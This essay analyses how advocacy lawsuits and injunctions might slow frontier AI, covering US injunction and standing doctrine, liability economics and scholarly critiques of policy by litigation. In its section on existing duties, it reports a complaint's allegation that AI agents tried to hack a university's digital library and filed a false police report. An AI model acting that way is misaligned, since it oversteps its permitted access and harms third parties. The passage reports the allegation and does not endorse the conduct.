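# Court Injunctions and Advocacy Lawsuits as a Brake on AI Deployment

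## Injunctions, standing and the main kinds of lawsuit

Advocacy litigation means lawsuits that a campaigning group brings or backs to change a policy or practice, not only to compensate one victim. Such groups have gone to court over nuclear power stations, genetically modified crops and facial recognition, and now over artificial intelligence. On November 12, 2026, four US nonprofits asked a California judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit from developing or deploying new models, as reported in ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). A day later, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The suit targets frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Whether such lawsuits can slow AI down,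 and whether a slowdown won in court would make the technology safer, depends largely on what judges can order and who may ask them.

### What a court can order

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A defendant that disobeys is in contempt of court and faces penalties, often fines that grow until it complies. A court grants a permanent injunction at the end of a case, if the plaintiff wins. A preliminary injunction, which Florida calls a temporary injunction, comes before trial and prevents harm while the case is running. Anyone trying to slow a fast-moving technology will usually want a preliminary injunction, because a lawsuit can take years and the disputed product may be obsolete by the time of judgment.

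Damages are money for harm that has already happened, and a company can pay them and carry on as before. Vacatur is a court's cancellation of a government decision, such as a permit or approval, so it can halt a project only if the project needs one. ABC News notes that Congress has stopped short of regulating AI, so training a model requires no general federal licence that a court could cancel, though a data centre may need several permits. In a settlement, the two sides write the terms themselves and can agree to things that no judge would have imposed. Breaching a settlement is contempt if a judge has entered it as a court order; otherwise, the plaintiff generally has to sue again for breach of contract.

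Federal judges decide whether to grant a preliminary injunction using the test in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). The plaintiff must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. Irreparable harm is harm that money cannot put right afterwards.

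In the case, environmental groups sought to protect whales by restricting the Navy's use of sonar in anti-submarine training off southern California. They argued that the Navy had to prepare a full environmental impact statement under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a 1970 US law that requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they act. A district judge first banned the sonar outright and then, after an appeal, allowed it under six restrictions, including a requirement to switch it off whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The appeals court upheld the restrictions, partly because the groups had shown a "possibility" of irreparable harm.

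The U.S. Supreme Court called that standard too lenient because the harm has to be likely. The groups would have lost even if the sonar did irreparable harm. Chief Justice Roberts lifted the two restrictions that the Navy had challenged because he thought the public interest in trained crews plainly outweighed injury to an unknown number of animals. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, preferred a sliding scale on which a very strong legal claim makes up for less certain harm.

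Two points in the majority opinion matter for suits against new technologies. Roberts stressed that the Navy had trained with sonar in those waters for 40 years, so this was not "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects". A plaintiff suing over a technology without such a record could try to use that remark. He also noted that the groups claimed the Navy had to write a study, which a judge could order without stopping the exercises, at least when a halt credibly threatened national security. So a plaintiff who wants a halt does better with a law that makes the activity itself unlawful than with one that only requires paperwork.

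The Supreme Court set out a matching test for permanent injunctions in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). The plaintiff has already won by this stage, so it no longer needs to show likely success. It must show that it has suffered an irreparable injury, that remedies such as damages are inadequate, that the balance of hardships justifies an order, and that the order would not harm the public interest. A jury had found that eBay infringed MercExchange's patent on a kind of online market, but the trial judge refused an injunction. The appeals court reversed that decision, applying a general rule that patent owners who win get an injunction. The Supreme Court threw out both decisions because each rested on a blanket rule. Proof that a defendant broke the law does not by itself entitle the plaintiff to an injunction. In a separate opinion, Justice Kennedy warned that some patent owners used the threat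 of an injunction to demand high fees, and that damages might well be enough in such cases.

### Whom an order protects

In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court added a limit on the reach of federal injunctions. Three district judges had blocked President Trump's executive order on birthright citizenship for everyone in the country, not only for the people and states that had sued. Six justices held that such "universal injunctions" probably exceed the powers of federal courts. Justice Barrett argued that Congress gave federal courts their power over injunctions in 1789 and modelled it on the power of English courts, which granted relief only to the parties in front of them.

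A judge may still give the plaintiff complete relief, even if other people also benefit. Barrett's example is a neighbour who blasts loud music all night. The only workable order is to turn the music down, which helps everyone on the street, but only the person who sued can go back to court to enforce it.

The consequences for AI depend on the defendant. An order to stop training a model would resemble the loud-music case, since no company can halt a training run for one plaintiff and continue it for everyone else. But a government agency could stop using a scoring algorithm on five named benefit claimants and keep using it on the rest. The U.S. Supreme Court pointed plaintiffs in that position to the class action, in which a few people sue for everyone with the same claim. They have to show that the group is too large for its members to sue together, that its members share common questions,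 that their own claims are typical and that they will represent the others adequately. According to the online guide *Trump v CASA*, a federal court in New Hampshire certified a nationwide class within two weeks of the ruling, and an appeals court upheld universal relief for a group of states later in July 2025.

The justices left open whether a federal court may vacate an agency's decision for everyone, so the new limit may not apply to challenges to permits. Under any version of the rule, an injunction doesn't bind companies outside the lawsuit, so if a court stops five AI developers, a sixth can continue, whether it is in the same city or in China.

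### Standing, and the trouble with future harm

A court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, meaning a sufficient stake in the dispute. In federal court, this requirement comes from Article III of the Constitution, which limits judges to deciding actual "cases" and "controversies". The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that the plaintiff must show an injury that has happened or probably will, that the defendant caused or will cause it, and that the requested relief would probably remedy it. A case that fails this test often ends before discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and testimony, so the plaintiff gets neither a court order nor the defendant's files.

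Fear of a future harm is a weak basis for standing. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law on the day it took effect. They worked with foreign contacts whom the government probably wanted to monitor, and expected that their own calls and emails would be intercepted too. The justices voted five to four that the plaintiffs lacked standing. A threatened injury has to be "certainly impending", and theirs depended on five guesses: that the government would target those contacts, that it would use this law and not another, that a special court would approve, that the interception would work, and that it would catch the plaintiffs' side of the conversation. Some plaintiffs had already spent money on precautions, such as travelling abroad to talk in person. This spending did not give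 them standing, because otherwise anybody could create standing by spending money to avoid a hypothetical danger.

The rule is even stricter for people seeking damages. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly marked thousands of customers as possible matches for names on a list of suspected terrorists and criminals. The U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that only people concretely harmed by the violation could seek damages in federal court, according to SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. Of the 8,185 people in the class, only 1,853 had their reports sent to potential creditors, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2021). The other 6,332 could not seek damages because they had only faced a risk of harm. But the Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* also confirms that a risk of future harm can support a claim for an injunction if it is "sufficiently imminent and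 substantial".

That leaves little room to sue for someone who fears a disaster from a future AI system. The plaintiff would have to ask for an injunction rather than damages, and show that the disaster is imminent without guessing at what hackers, regulators or developers will do next. This is hard for a harm that has never occurred. The Supreme Court has also rejected the argument that a plaintiff should be allowed to sue because nobody else is in a better position to do so, first in *Clapper* and again in 2024, when it wrote that some issues belong to the political process.

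The 2024 case also limits campaigning groups' ability to sue in federal court. Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion had challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decisions to loosen its rules on mifepristone, an abortion drug, and a district judge had in effect ordered the drug off the market. The U.S. Supreme Court, which had already paused that order, unanimously held that the plaintiffs lacked standing. The associations had claimed as an injury the time and money they diverted to studies, petitions and public education. The Court wrote that a group with no other injury "cannot spend its way into standing". The four nonprofits in the November 2026 suit also say that they have had to divert resources, but they sued in a state court, which Article III does not bind.

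### Five kinds of suit

A plaintiff also needs a cause of action, the legal right or duty that a lawsuit relies on. In suits over risky technologies, causes of action come from five main sources, and a single complaint may combine several.

One kind of lawsuit asks a court to review a government approval. The plaintiff sues the agency, not the company, and argues that officials skipped a step or misread the law, as in the sonar and mifepristone cases. If the plaintiff wins, the court usually vacates the approval or orders the agency to redo the work. The agency can then often reach the same decision with better reasons.

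In a product liability suit, an injured person argues that a manufacturer designed its product badly or failed to warn of its dangers. In 2024 Megan Garcia, of Florida, sued the chatbot company Character.AI, alleging that its product had contributed to her son's suicide. The usual remedy is damages, so a suit that slows the company does so mostly through the cost of further claims.

Consumer protection and public nuisance suits concern conduct towards the public. The November 2026 suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which lets private parties seek injunctions against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as health or safety. Cities and states have sued makers of lead paint and opioids for public nuisance, a concept whose vagueness attracts plaintiffs and worries defendants.

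Privacy and data protection laws are more precise. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 lets individuals sue companies that take their face or fingerprint data without consent. The American Civil Liberties Union used it in 2020 to sue Clearview AI, which had built a face-search engine from photographs on the internet.

Human rights suits rest on a constitution or a treaty, and the defendant is usually a government. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI, a Dutch system for flagging possible welfare fraud, violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

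### Who sues

An advocacy group can sue if it has been injured itself, or on behalf of members who have been. Otherwise, it can find an injured person and supply the lawyers, money and publicity. Garcia had this kind of help from the Tech Justice Law Project, a nonprofit. This solves the standing problem, but the client decides whether to settle and may reasonably prefer a confidential payment to a public ruling that changes the industry.

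State attorneys general avoid much of this. They are the chief legal officers of US states and can sue on behalf of their state's public. State consumer laws generally allow them to seek injunctions and civil penalties without identifying an injured customer, and to demand documents before filing a case. They are also politicians, most of them elected, with their own priorities.

In Europe the organisation itself more often has the right to sue. A 2020 European Union directive requires every member state to let approved bodies, such as consumer associations, bring collective actions against companies that break certain EU laws. EU lawmakers added the AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence, to those laws in 2024. An American class action, by contrast, needs a class member with standing to lead it. A European body seeking an injunction also does not have to prove that any consumer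 lost money or that the company was careless. But the loser normally bears at least part of the winner's legal costs, and courts on the continent offer little that resembles American discovery, so a group has to build most of its case from what it already knows.

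## The case for using the courts to slow AI

Public Citizen, a plaintiff in the November 2026 suit, is an American consumer organisation that Ralph Nader founded in 1971. On the web page for its press release about the case, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), the group writes that litigation can "meaningfully slow abuses of power". It has filed 55 suits against the Trump administration since Trump returned to office, according to a message to supporters that the social media user Suzette Sommer (2026) reposted.

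Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) started in 2024 and aims to prevent man-made pandemics and AI catastrophes. One of its projects concerned amicus briefs (arguments from someone outside a case) about research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. A LASST lawyer now represents the four nonprofits in the November suit. Tech Justice Law, which helped Megan Garcia sue Character.AI, works mainly for people who say a product has already hurt them or their families.

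Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, has brought both types of case. In March 2026, weeks after he opened his own law firm, the firm sued OpenAI on behalf of a woman who alleges that long conversations with ChatGPT caused her severe psychiatric harm (Redmond, 2026, *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*). In November he filed the nonprofits' suit to stop the development of new models. The arguments for going to court do not support both types of case equally.

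### Legislatures can wait

A judge has to rule on a lawsuit, even if only to dismiss it, while a legislature can let a bill die without a vote. That difference drew Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar of philosophy and neuroscience who lives in Hawaii, to the courts. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he writes that he spent two years working with state legislators on bills for an AI safety office and a precautionary approach to regulation, but the bills died early. In 2025 he asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company adopted safety measures it had itself called for. OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president, and Hunt objected that neither had done anything about it.

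He was largely right about Congress, but several states have acted. Connecticut's governor signed an AI law in May 2026 that protects whistleblowers at frontier developers and covers hiring tools and AI companions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI models, cybersecurity and reactions from the Trump administration*. California requires developers to disclose information about their training data. These provisions don't limit how capable a model a company may train, so the gap the plaintiffs describe is real. A judge might still conclude that lawmakers considered AI and chose to impose lighter duties. The gap may also narrow, because the Democrats who won back Congress in November 2026 are stressing the need to regulate AI, according to the Associated Press story on the nonprofits' suit.

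A judge's duty to respond is also of limited value, because the response may be that the plaintiff lacks standing, as it was for the doctors who challenged the abortion drug mifepristone. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* found lawyers wary of the idea that anyone could sue to stop an AI disaster before it happened.

### Existing duties

Public Citizen maintains that no new statute is needed. Its message to supporters says the November suit asks the court to "apply existing law". Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* gives the principle behind this, which is that conduct that would be illegal or dangerous if a person did it should not become acceptable just because the harm comes through software. Tech Justice Law's lawyers therefore use old doctrines such as product liability, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. They also reject the industry's argument that AI products are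 constitutionally protected speech and so beyond regulation.

Some evidence suggests that juries will accept this approach. In March 2026, a jury found Instagram and YouTube liable for their design choices, a verdict Tech Justice Law called a seminal moment. The case concerned social media, not AI, but the jury was willing to judge the design of software much as it might judge that of a car.

The principle works best when an AI system does something the law forbids people to do. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the four nonprofits allege that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. A person who did either on purpose could face prosecution. Many offences require intent, so a company whose software did these things without instructions may have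 been careless rather than criminal, but carelessness can also be grounds for a lawsuit.

Training a more capable model is harder to fit into this scheme because it has no obvious human equivalent. No law forbids people to become more capable, even if they might later misuse what they learn. Platkin tries to cover training with a broader rule. In the message that Sommer reposted, he calls it "patently illegal" to develop and release products that a company knows are unsafe "in any respect". That can't be right as stated, since product liability law does not require a product to be free of danger, and companies lawfully sell chainsaws and chemotherapy drugs.

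### When nobody can pay for the harm

Damages are supposed to make companies careful by making them pay for the accidents they cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (1986) explained why this fails when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident with a $100,000 liability the same as one with a $30,000 liability, because either would take everything they have.

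A company with $1 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm would create $1 billion in expected harm. Its expected payment would be only $10 million, 1% of what it owns. A $100 million safety measure that halved the risk would spare other people $500 million in expected harm but save the company only $5 million, so liability alone would give the company no reason to buy it.

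Shavell found that companies without enough assets to pay for the harm they might cause may take too little care and may take up activities they should have avoided. In his example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, even though it would not build the plant if it had to bear all the losses.

Large AI developers could pay the damages for most accidents. Google and Meta could pay enormous sums. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, and then prepared to sell shares. The threat of damages can still work as a deterrent for a death, a data breach or even a very expensive hack, but not for a catastrophe. Sellers reports that Anthropic warned investors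 that such an incident could exceed the capacity of insurers, and no company could compensate the families of millions of dead.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters for which compensation would not be feasible. He wants courts to charge for that expected harm before a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages (payments beyond compensation) in lawsuits over smaller accidents.

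Suppose a flaw in an AI system creates a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but nobody could collect $10 trillion afterwards. The same flaw also has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a $50 million accident. If a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer would face an extra expected cost of $1 billion before releasing the system, which equals the expected harm to others from the disaster.

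American courts could not easily do this today. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil identifies two obstacles: plaintiffs have to prove negligence, and the law greatly limits punitive damages. He would replace negligence with strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, activities for which the law already imposes strict liability.

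Weil calls his reforms much more controversial than his account of current law, though he thinks most critics doubt either the risk of catastrophe or the political prospects of his plan. He also concedes that his reforms might lead developers to work hard to prevent the small accidents that trigger punitive damages while doing little about the large ones. In an online comment, he therefore limits the extra damages to cases where the most cost-effective way of preventing the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. That seems sensible, but a jury would have to decide a difficult technical question about a disaster that had not happened. The developer would also need to have the $10 billion, or the original problem returns.

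Other scholars expect less from liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mainly as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate frontier AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them.

### From damages to a halt

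Weil's proposal would make developers pay for the risks they create. A developer that expected to earn more than it would have to pay could continue, whereas an injunction could order it to stop. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), a summary of a talk Weil gave in February 2026, describes a framework of strict liability, punitive damages and insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, and does not mention injunctions. Tech Justice Law published a framework for court remedies in May 2026, but it concerns lawsuits over social media and chatbots, not the training of frontier models.

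The best scholarly support for stopping conduct in advance comes from older work that isn't about AI. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, considers an act that brings someone a benefit of $50 and has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 in harm. The expected harm is $100, so the act is not worth doing. If the person pays only after an accident, liability deters only people with at least $500, because a 10% chance of losing $500 is an expected cost of $50. A certain penalty of $100 for the act itself would deter anyone with at least $50. Where even penalties would have little effect, Shavell prefers prevention, and he writes that an injunction may be the best way to control a firm with few assets that could cause great harm. If the nonprofits are right about the scale of the danger, this argument applies to every AI developer, because even the richest could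 not pay for the harm it might cause.

When public authorities know less about a danger than the people creating it, they should usually intervene later, because actual harm is evidence of how dangerous the activity was. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four considerations for choosing between liability after an accident and safety rules before it. A judge knows far less than a developer about a new model, which favours waiting. Administrative cost usually does too, since most risky acts cause no accident and so need no lawsuit. The chance that the developer can't pay for the harm and the chance that nobody will sue both favour acting earlier, and they become overwhelming if the accident could kill most potential plaintiffs. Waiting for evidence makes sense for a faulty chatbot but not for an irreversible disaster, though plaintiffs then need some other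 way to show the judge that the danger is real.

Besides a halt, governments could address the judgment-proof problem by requiring developers to buy insurance or hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that insurance can weaken the incentive to be careful if insurers cannot observe what their customers do. In his earlier nuclear example, a utility worth $200 million with a $1 billion policy might skip safety inspections that it would have paid for if its own money had been at risk. Insurers may also be unable to cover an AI catastrophe at all. Asset requirements can shut out small companies that could have paid for the average harm they cause. Both requirements would normally need legislation, whereas an injunction is one of the few preventive measures a court can order without waiting for Congress.

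### What discovery could reveal

In Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, Ben Rashkovich of LASST complains that "the public knows almost nothing" about what developers train their models on. His group had just filed a brief defending California's disclosure law against a challenge from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Discovery can expose much more than such a law, including internal emails and test results. Platkin's client in the March case alleges that OpenAI suppressed evidence of ChatGPT's dangers, according to New Jersey Globe's *Platkin firm sues OpenAI after chat program allegedly drove woman to delusions*. Outsiders would struggle to test that allegation without the company's files.

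Regulators may already have these facts. The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14, 2026, and the EU's AI Office also sent both companies requests for information, according to news reports that Bot Mutiny summarises. An agency can make such demands without persuading a judge that it has a valid claim. But lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers the incidents, and an agency may keep what it learns to itself or lose interest after an election. A private plaintiff has a stronger motive to keep investigating, though the public may not see the results, because judges often let companies keep documents confidential and many cases settle before trial.

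### The developers' own warnings

American courts generally allow plaintiffs to use a defendant's own statements against it, and AI companies have publicly acknowledged serious risks. Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company devoted 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Such statements would make it hard for a developer to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger, which matters for claims of negligence or failure to warn and for punitive damages.

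The statements are much weaker evidence that a disaster is likely or close. US law requires companies selling shares to disclose possible risks, and a cautious lawyer will include remote ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, but he was talking about AI as a whole, not a particular company's next model. The nonprofits also quote a 2015 remark by Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Hunt cites it too, but admits that Altman was probably joking.

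Hunt wants a pause until OpenAI restores past commitments, including its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research. A judge wouldn't need to estimate the odds of a catastrophe to check whether OpenAI had kept such a promise, but Hunt would still have to show that breaking it was unlawful.

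## The case against using the courts to slow AI

Some opponents of these lawsuits think AI should not slow down at all, and would oppose even a quick, cheap and well-drafted court order. President Trump wants rapid development to keep the United States ahead of China. He has mostly encouraged AI companies to police themselves, though the Associated Press story on the November suit reports that he is open to more guardrails. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) reports that his White House also tried to block a Utah bill that would have made developers disclose their safety and child-protection plans, calling it "unfixable".

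Mark Lemley is a law professor whose clients include the image-generator company Stability AI. In remarks on Stanford Law School's website, he hopes that people will find ways to accommodate a technology they value, but warns that one wrong case could accidentally bring the industry's development to "a screeching halt". That has not happened so far. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Ltgn v. AI cs in United States* (2026) counts 139 American copyright suits against AI companies by the end of August 2026, and the large developers have kept releasing models.

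Other critics want strict safety rules but think judges are the wrong people to write them. Their arguments are harder for the plaintiffs to answer, because these critics can accept everything the plaintiffs say about the danger. They can also draw on about fifty years of scholarship on what courts do badly, though most of it concerns harbours, schools and federal agencies.

### Problems with too many parts

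A judge hears evidence and arguments from the parties and must reach a decision that responds to them. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, the Harvard legal philosopher Fuller (1978) argued that this method fails for "polycentric" problems, in which each part of the solution affects all the others. He compared them to a spider web, where pulling one strand shifts the tension everywhere, and pulling twice as hard may snap a strand and produce a different pattern of tension.

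Suppose a court had to set every price in an economy. Raising the price of aluminium would change the demand for dozens of steels and plastics, and each of those changes would have further effects. A rise of three cents would also affect different people from a rise of four, so the judge could not work out in advance who deserved a hearing.

Fuller thought such problems could go unnoticed in ordinary cases. In his example, an injured person sues a railway, and the court rules that the company was negligent not to build an underpass at a crossing. The crossing is like every other on the line, so the railway has to build underpasses at all of them. Blasting accidents during construction might kill more people than would have died at crossings with only warning signs. Nobody in court had a reason to raise this, because the case was about one crossing.

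A freeze on new AI models could go wrong in a similar way. The judge would hear from four nonprofits and five companies, but might not hear from hospitals or from security teams that use the models to find software flaws. The judge would have to define a "new" model, decide whether a safety fix to an old model counts, and specify which test results would justify lifting the freeze. The answers would affect one another and need revising as the technology changed, and Fuller thought courts were too slow to keep up even with changing prices.

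Some plaintiffs already ask for continuing supervision. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death. Besides damages, they want age verification, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, says in Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable* that this request "amounts to public policy".

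American judges have run complicated programmes before. Harold Greene, a federal judge in Washington, supervised the break-up of AT&T's telephone monopoly for more than a decade. But AT&T and the Justice Department had negotiated the terms, which fits Fuller's view that polycentric problems should be settled by contract or by a manager with authority over the whole. Fuller also conceded that nearly every lawsuit has some polycentric elements, and that courts can cope if they revise their precedents as new cases expose the difficulties. His objection is therefore much stronger against a judge who designs a safety regime than against one who bans a single practice. Because his argument is mostly about what trials are for, past cases can't refute it outright, though they can show how well judges have managed.

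### Policy by lawsuit

Robert Kagan, a political scientist at Berkeley, calls the American habit of making policy through lawsuits "adversarial legalism". His 2001 book *Adversarial Legalism* defines it as "party-and-lawyer-dominated legal contestation", according to the review essay *The Same Only Different*. Other rich democracies leave more policy questions to officials or to negotiation between business and labour.

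Kagan's best-known example is the dredging of Oakland's harbour, a case the political scientists Thomas Burke and Jeb Barnes retell in an essay for the Niskanen Center. The port needed deeper water for larger ships, and Congress approved the work in 1986. The first plan was to dump the mud in San Francisco Bay. When people objected, the port chose a site along the coast, and an environmental group sued because it wanted the mud taken 50 miles out to sea. A settlement moved most of the mud to a site 10 miles out. A fishing group challenged that plan in federal court and lost, but another group halted it in state court with a different legal argument. The port tried a river delta next, and a water agency sued. In 1992 the port got permission for a plan that put some of the mud in the bay, as the first plan had proposed. The dredging was finished in 1995, after nine years of litigation in which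 nobody had established that any of the plans was dangerous.

Kagan blamed the lack of a body with authority to settle the matter. A deal between the leading groups did not stop a smaller one from suing. Defenders of litigation can point out that this also lets outsiders take part, and Burke and Barnes agree that the system adapts more easily to new problems than a bureaucracy does. Kagan accepts that the threat of a lawsuit can protect public values while it slows regulators, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulation in a Litigious State*.

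The port could not dump its mud without approval, but an AI developer can keep training models while a case drags on, unless the judge grants a preliminary injunction. Without one, delay helps the defendant, though somebody who wants AI to slow down might regard nine years of it as a success. The legal site Lawfare argues that while judges deliberate, businesses build AI into their work and investors commit money, which can change the outcome of the case. It calculates that the AI spending planned by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 would rank 25th among the world's economies. A judge weighing the hardship to each side would find a halt more costly each year.

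Governments can move faster than courts when they want to. The June 2026 briefing from the law firm Faegre Drinker covers both the launch of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model and the federal government's suspension of it. That gives critics who want strict rules a reason to lobby the executive branch. The plaintiffs could answer that the government can also restore a model quickly, and that the same White House fought a disclosure bill in Utah.

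Kagan's *Do Lawyers Cause Adversarial Legalism?* reports that international comparisons have repeatedly found that costly court action, or the prospect of it, shapes policy more in the United States than in other rich democracies. The claim is easy to check in principle by counting the years and legal fees. But the comparisons do not prove that relying less on courts would work in the United States, where, as Burke and Barnes stress, people turn to lawsuits partly because they distrust experts and officials.

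### Courts without allies

*The Hollow Hope*, by the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg, is the standard statement of the view that courts seldom bring about major social reform. *Dynamic, Regressive, or Obstructionist Courts?* (Dixon 2024) sets out Rosenberg's three constraints on courts: constitutional rights are limited, judges are not fully independent of the other branches, and courts lack the tools to develop policies and carry them out. Even a favourable ruling usually changes little unless others reward compliance or punish defiance, the market can implement it, or officials who already wanted to act can use it to justify doing so.

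His main evidence is school segregation. In 1954 the Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* that segregated public schools were unconstitutional, but ten years later schools in the South had hardly changed. Those schools desegregated after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and an education funding act in 1965. Segregated districts then stood to lose federal money, and the executive branch proved willing to enforce the laws.

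In *Ideological Preferences and Hollow Hopes*, a reply to his critics, Rosenberg points out that if courts cannot produce a change, the failure of every other institution doesn't make them able to. He was writing about campaigns for same-sex marriage, but the point also applies to Tamlyn Hunt and others, who argue that they have to sue over AI because Congress has done nothing. Rosenberg adds that lawsuits draw people and money away from politics. He looked for indirect benefits, such as inspiring activists or changing public opinion, and found little evidence of them.

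Several scholars think Rosenberg's test is too hard. Dixon cites Mark Tushnet, who questions its time frame, and Kim Lane Scheppele, who doubts that anyone can reliably say what would have happened without a ruling. Dixon also points to India, where the Supreme Court ordered school lunches across the country in 2001. She and Rishad Chowdhury found that the order helped the programme expand, partly because political and social movements already supported it. The court succeeded, but the case still fits Rosenberg's theory reasonably well.

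Rosenberg's theory is also narrower than its title suggests, because he limits it to nationwide reforms that extend basic rights and goods to people who lack them. He agrees that product liability suits over asbestos, cars and tobacco had major effects, and a suit over a chatbot's design belongs with those cases. A freeze on frontier models would also be easier to enforce than desegregation, which depended on school districts all over the South, because only five companies would have to obey and a court can easily find and fine them. Some AI chief executives have said they would support slower development so that safety work can catch up, according to the Associated Press. If they meant it, an order binding several rivals at once would give them the cover that Rosenberg describes.

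A court-ordered freeze would still need elected officials to tolerate it. Congress could amend the law behind a ruling it disliked, and a president who wants to outpace China would probably press for that. This is the critics' most testable argument, since Rosenberg asks only whether behaviour changed after a ruling and whether the ruling caused the change.

### Who gains when nothing happens

In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that his fellow liberals have made it too hard for government to act. He criticizes the many studies, hearings and court reviews that American agencies must go through. Each takes staff and time, and delay gives opponents a chance to lobby or wait for an election. He cites research suggesting that about one in three legal challenges to agency action succeeds. Agencies therefore weaken their rules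 or avoid bold ones.

Bagley argues that these procedures favour whoever gains from inaction, even though they look neutral. A company that must pay to comply with a rule can easily show an injury in court, while the people the rule would protect often cannot. Public Citizen once challenged a federal car-safety standard as too weak, and the appeals court dismissed the case because it found the added statistical risk to drivers too speculative. Even a victory may achieve little. In 2007 the Supreme Court rebuked the Environmental Protection Agency for refusing to say whether greenhouse gases contributed to climate change, but it could only cancel the refusal, and the Bush administration delayed until its term ended.

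Bagley lists AI among the new technologies that a government biased towards inaction will respond to too slowly. If Congress sets up a strong AI safety agency, developers could use the same procedures to delay its work. Elon Musk's AI company is already using the courts against California's disclosure law, as Transformer describes. Campaigners who defend easy access to the courts may be helping opponents who can afford to sue more often.

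The November 2026 plaintiffs can fairly answer that they are suing companies, so there is no agency action to delay. Whether Bagley's argument applies in a given case depends on whether the activity needs the government's permission. Procedural challenges once delayed reactors and genetically modified crops, and they can delay a data centre because it needs permits. They can't delay the training of a model, which needs no permit.

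### Suing over what the law recognises

A plaintiff needs standing and a cause of action, and people worried about the worst risks from AI may have neither. An author whose book a company copied has both, but someone who fears an engineered pandemic shares that fear with everybody else and has no particular injury to show. If companies respond to lawsuits, they will tend to fix whatever gets them sued, which could mean buying licences for training data while spending less on tests for dangerous capabilities. The 139 copyright suits show that copyright owners have a claim courts know how to hear, not that copyright is the largest danger from AI.

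Plaintiffs sometimes use narrow legal claims to raise broader fears about AI. One group sued over the collection of personal data to train AI, a privacy claim, and warned of threats to civilisation. Microsoft called the complaint 198 pages of "doomsday hyperbole" and said the plaintiffs had not identified any harm they had suffered individually (PC Gamer, *Microsoft says AI data privacy lawsuit 'devotes 198 pages to doomsday hyperbole'*).

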